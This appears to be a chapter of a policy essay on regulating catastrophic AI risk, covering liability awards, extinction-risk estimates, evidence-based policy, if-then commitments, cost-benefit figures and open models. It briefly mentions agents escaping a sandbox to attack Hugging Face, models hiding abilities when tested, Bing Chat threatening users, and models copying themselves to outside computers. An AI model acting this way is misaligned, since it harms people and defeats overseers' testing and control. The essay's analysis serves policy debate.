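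The amount would depend on both risks. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million, and a 1% chance of a related but smaller failure that costs $50 million. To make the developer bear the full expected cost of the disaster, a court would add $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion to the compensation for the smaller failure. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they could pay such awards and insurers would have a reason to inspect the developers' precautions.

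The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of the chance of disaster. If the chance were one in 100,000, the additional award would be $10 billion, and experts on AI risk often disagree by more than that factor of ten. American law also restricts such awards. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but in this example they are 20 times as large. California normally requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and SB 1047 would have kept that rule. Weil wants to allow these awards without malice or recklessness, which would probably take new legislation in many states.

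His proposal would suit an event like the attack on Hugging Face, where an identifiable victim could sue for its losses and ask the court to consider what else the agents might have done. But it requires such a victim. If agents escaped their sandbox but stayed on their developer's own network, no outsider would have a claim, and only a regulator that knew about the escape could act on it.

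## Is a disputed chance of extinction a good reason for legal duties?

Nobody could sue over human extinction, so a law meant to prevent it has to impose duties beforehand, while experts still disagree about whether the danger is real. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone, or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
2. Nobody could undo that harm or compensate anyone for it.
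3. Developers that compete with one another will invest too little in preventing it.
4. Proof of the danger may come too late to be useful.
5. Legal duties on a few developers would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

If this argument is right, legislators should impose legal duties before they have proof of the risk. But someone who believes AI might kill everyone can still vote against a particular bill, because the bill might do nothing to prevent it.

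### How likely does the harm have to be?

To justify a law, its supporters need some idea of how likely the harm is. It isn't enough that nobody can prove AI will not cause extinction, because nobody can prove that aliens will not invade either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has an estimate of extinction risk from AI good enough to justify a law.

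Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, because there are no comparable past cases and no tested theory. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.

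A forecaster's record on other questions does little to show whether their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

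They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because they think a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

However, the risk could still be high even if estimates of it are unreliable. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a sensible rule for judging a ban, but developers may also be exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, so respect for freedom does not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

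Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of existential risk and would help even if that risk were negligible. A duty to test models and report incidents could meet that standard, because the tests and reports would also help prevent ordinary cyberattacks. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder to defend by that standard.

### Does irreversible harm justify any cost?

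*Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its idea, as the title suggests, is that even a small chance of harm deserves serious attention if the harm is large enough.

If taken too far, weighing a risk by the size of the possible loss becomes a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction means losing everyone who might ever live, even a one-in-a-trillion chance could outweigh poverty, disease and war. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people in AI safety reason like this.

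Some people who want more done about catastrophes also reject arguments based on the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot use such an argument because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They base their case on standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This method can justify more spending on prevention without giving any special weight to future generations.

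Caution can also do irreversible harm. If a rule delays a useful medical model by a year, nobody can compensate the patients who die in the meantime. Unlike extinction, though, a bad rule can be repealed. This is a reason to prefer rules that expire or that legislators must review regularly over the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

### Would developers be careful enough without a law?

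Even without a law, developers have some reason to keep their models under control, if only because customers want software that does what they ask. But a developer pays the full cost of a safeguard and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees could spend $100 million to reduce the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. This would prevent 340 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, at about $294,000 each, but only 0.005 expected deaths among the company's own staff, at $20 billion each. The company therefore has little financial reason to buy a safeguard that would be good value for the country, especially if a rival goes ahead without one.

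Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calls the AI laboratories' externalities "huge" and thinks the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), citing an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety and calling the underinvestment in safety "colossal".

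Publication counts are a crude measure of effort, since companies do much of their safety work privately and a single good method might be worth many papers. Companies also sometimes accept large costs voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos. The premise therefore describes a tendency, and does not show that every developer will neglect safety or how severe the neglect will be.

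### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it is too late. The dilemma is sharpest for dangers that depend on future abilities, which researchers can study only through modelling, laboratory work and theory. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend how long governments should wait.

Critics of regulation often say lawmakers should wait. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others took a more moderate position, calling for strong evidence only for "highly committal policy".

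Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and answer that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. Companies decide what to reveal. When Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have helped other researchers understand it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Subtle harms are also harder to measure than obvious ones. And a run of successes can mislead, as it did before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth flight.

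Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the testimony of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of smokers, but no comparable evidence exists for extinction caused by AI. Industries sometimes demand proof to delay regulation, but legislators also need some way to reject false alarms.

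Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by making them assess risks and record the results. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these cost less and produce the missing evidence.

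They list 15 process measures, including registration, outside assessments, security reports, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. As of February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted many of the others. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several of these measures to California in June 2025, so people who disagree about how much proof a ban would need can still agree on disclosure.

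Critics may object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious problem is that a report makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it.

### If-then rules

One way to connect evidence to action is to decide on the action in advance. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes developers' promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. For example, if a model can copy itself to another company's computers without help, a rule might require its developer to keep it off the internet until an independent tester has checked the safeguards.

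Legislators can support this without agreeing on the chance of extinction. Someone who expects such a model next year gets a guarantee, and someone who thinks no one will ever build one gives up very little.

If-then rules have three main weaknesses. Models may recognise a test and hide an ability. The results may be unclear, as they were when Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. A good rule would state what to do in that case, because otherwise a company could treat every unclear result as a pass. Finally, the necessary safeguard may not exist when the ability appears, and then the rule becomes a requirement to stop.

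SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. If a state set some of these itself, they would be harder to weaken under commercial pressure, but officials would have to keep them up to date.

### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

American officials already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether a road improvement is worth building. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure adds up what many people would pay to reduce a small risk, and is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

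Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and a rule removes one hundredth of that risk. Count only the 340 million people in the United States, and ignore future generations and smaller disasters. The value of the rule is then

chance × share removed × people × value of a life
= 0.001 × 0.01 × 340 million × $14.2 million
≈ $48 billion.

The rule prevents 3,400 expected deaths. If ten developers each spent $50 million a year to comply, the total cost over ten years would be $5 billion, and the benefit would be almost ten times as large.

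The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of the rule |
|---|---|
| None | $48 billion |
| The chance of extinction is 1% | $483 billion |
| The chance is 0.01% | $4.8 billion |
| The chance is one in a million | $48 million |
| The rule removes a tenth of the risk | $483 billion |
| The rule removes a thousandth of the risk | $4.8 billion |
| A life is worth $9.1 million, the figure for 2012 | $31 billion |
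| The deaths would come in 20 years, discounted at 3% a year | $27 billion |
| All 8 billion people count, at the American value | $1.1 trillion |
| The rule increases the risk by a hundredth | −$48 billion |

The result depends much more on the chance of extinction and the share of that risk the rule removes than on the official value of a life. People argue much less about the share than about the chance. A $5 billion rule would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone dying by about one in a million, a change too small to measure. The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, for example if a rule slowed careful developers and let careless ones overtake them.

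The calculation can hold even for people who think extinction is unlikely. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller experiment put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. The example also avoids the problem of infinite stakes in Pascal's wager because it puts a finite value on the loss. If the chance were one in a million, the same $5 billion rule would be a waste of money.

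Compliance may not be the main cost, however. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so if the rule held back useful AI enough to reduce output by 0.2% for one year, it would cost about $58 billion, more than the $48 billion it was worth. A stricter measure could justify a larger loss of output, but only if it worked. For example, a pause that halved the same 0.1% risk would be worth about $2.4 trillion, or roughly 8% of a year's output.

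### How much should society spend?

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones then models a society that spends money each year to reduce a single risk of extinction. His main calculation leaves out future generations.

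Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk after ten years, at most half of which could be eliminated. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, far more than any government has considered. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in the rest.

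The zeros follow from a simple test. Spending is worthwhile only if

E × T × W > 1,

where E is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per person. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, W falls to 0.06 and the result is 0.3, so society should spend nothing.

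A rule against the same 0.1% risk was worth $48 billion in the earlier example. That example assumed the rule would remove a hundredth of the risk. Jones instead assumes a price for each reduction, and at that price a 0.1% risk is not worth reducing. Nobody knows the true price. A cheap precaution that worked well would be worth taking even against a small risk.

Jones's estimate also supports spending rather than any particular legal duty. A government that accepted it could pay for safety research, perhaps through the tax on AI chips that he suggests studying, without imposing legal duties on developers.

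Other economic models give very different results. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. Under their baseline assumptions, society should build it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. Yet Jones describes his earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. These models show which assumptions matter, but their results vary too much for a legislature to use them to decide how much risk to accept.

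### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, rejected the 2023 pause letter even though it cited their paper. They argued that it distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, by focusing on imaginary dangers. A related objection comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

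The best experimental evidence is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

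In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

Reading a few headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and a legislature's time and money are more limited than a survey participant's capacity to worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against individuals becoming distracted, but don't show what happens to regulators' attention or research funding.

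Concern about future risks can compete with concern about present harms when both need space in the same document, but it does not have to. A draft of the EU's code left large-scale discrimination off the compulsory list that included loss of control. Newsom, however, signed more than a dozen bills on present harms in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the further claim that talk of extinction feeds excitement about AI and draws in investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then caused the worry. Even if the talk attracted money, critics would still need to show that the money made present harms harder to address.

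Extinction may not be a very effective message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A politician who worries mainly about extinction may therefore have good reason to campaign on something else.

### Do the duties favour large companies?

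Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. If tests, paperwork and auditors cost a developer $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. A large company might welcome such a rule because it hurts smaller competitors more. Sam Altman's request for licences in 2023 made this motive easy to suspect.

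The companies have not acted as if frontier laws would benefit them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups also opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

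Revenue thresholds protect the smallest developers but move the burden to those just above the line. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its duties increase in steps. The objection would be much stronger if fear of extinction led to licensing than it is against SB 53, because a licence lets officials keep a newcomer out of the market and a duty to publish a safety plan does not.

A rule that is good for the public can also benefit a company. Legislators who suspect the company's motive can ask whether the rule would still be worth having if a smaller competitor had proposed it.

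### What about open models?

Open models are useful to researchers and businesses, particularly those with little money, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. But a duty to prevent catastrophe is harder to meet for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot recall them or monitor how people use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade people to give up open models because of a speculative risk. Those people would bear much of the burden, and they may reasonably reject the forecast used to justify it. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against requiring tests before release. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw the model the same day, but a developer can't recall published weights, so it has to decide before release whether to accept the risk.

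SB 53 treats open and closed models alike, requiring disclosure from the developers of both. A stricter law could require developers to give outside testers access a few months before publishing the weights. That would delay the benefits of an open model without removing them. A law that ended open releases could make AI less safe in one respect, since independent researchers need the weights for some of their work on how models go wrong.

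### Would resilience be a better use of effort?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of existential risk, so they favour measures that are useful whether or not those estimates are right. The main example is resilience, which Bengio and colleagues suggest building by strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. A hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for an attack by an AI agent, an ordinary criminal attack or a power cut, so the money is well spent even if the chance of extinction is zero.

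Resilience helps less against an AI system that keeps attacking while people try to recover, and it cannot help after extinction. Its supporters can answer that good defences would also make it harder for such a system to gain power. That depends on defenders keeping up with the models' abilities, and they cannot do so if they learn about a new ability only after someone has used it against them. Resilience therefore works better alongside duties to test models and report incidents than as a replacement for them.
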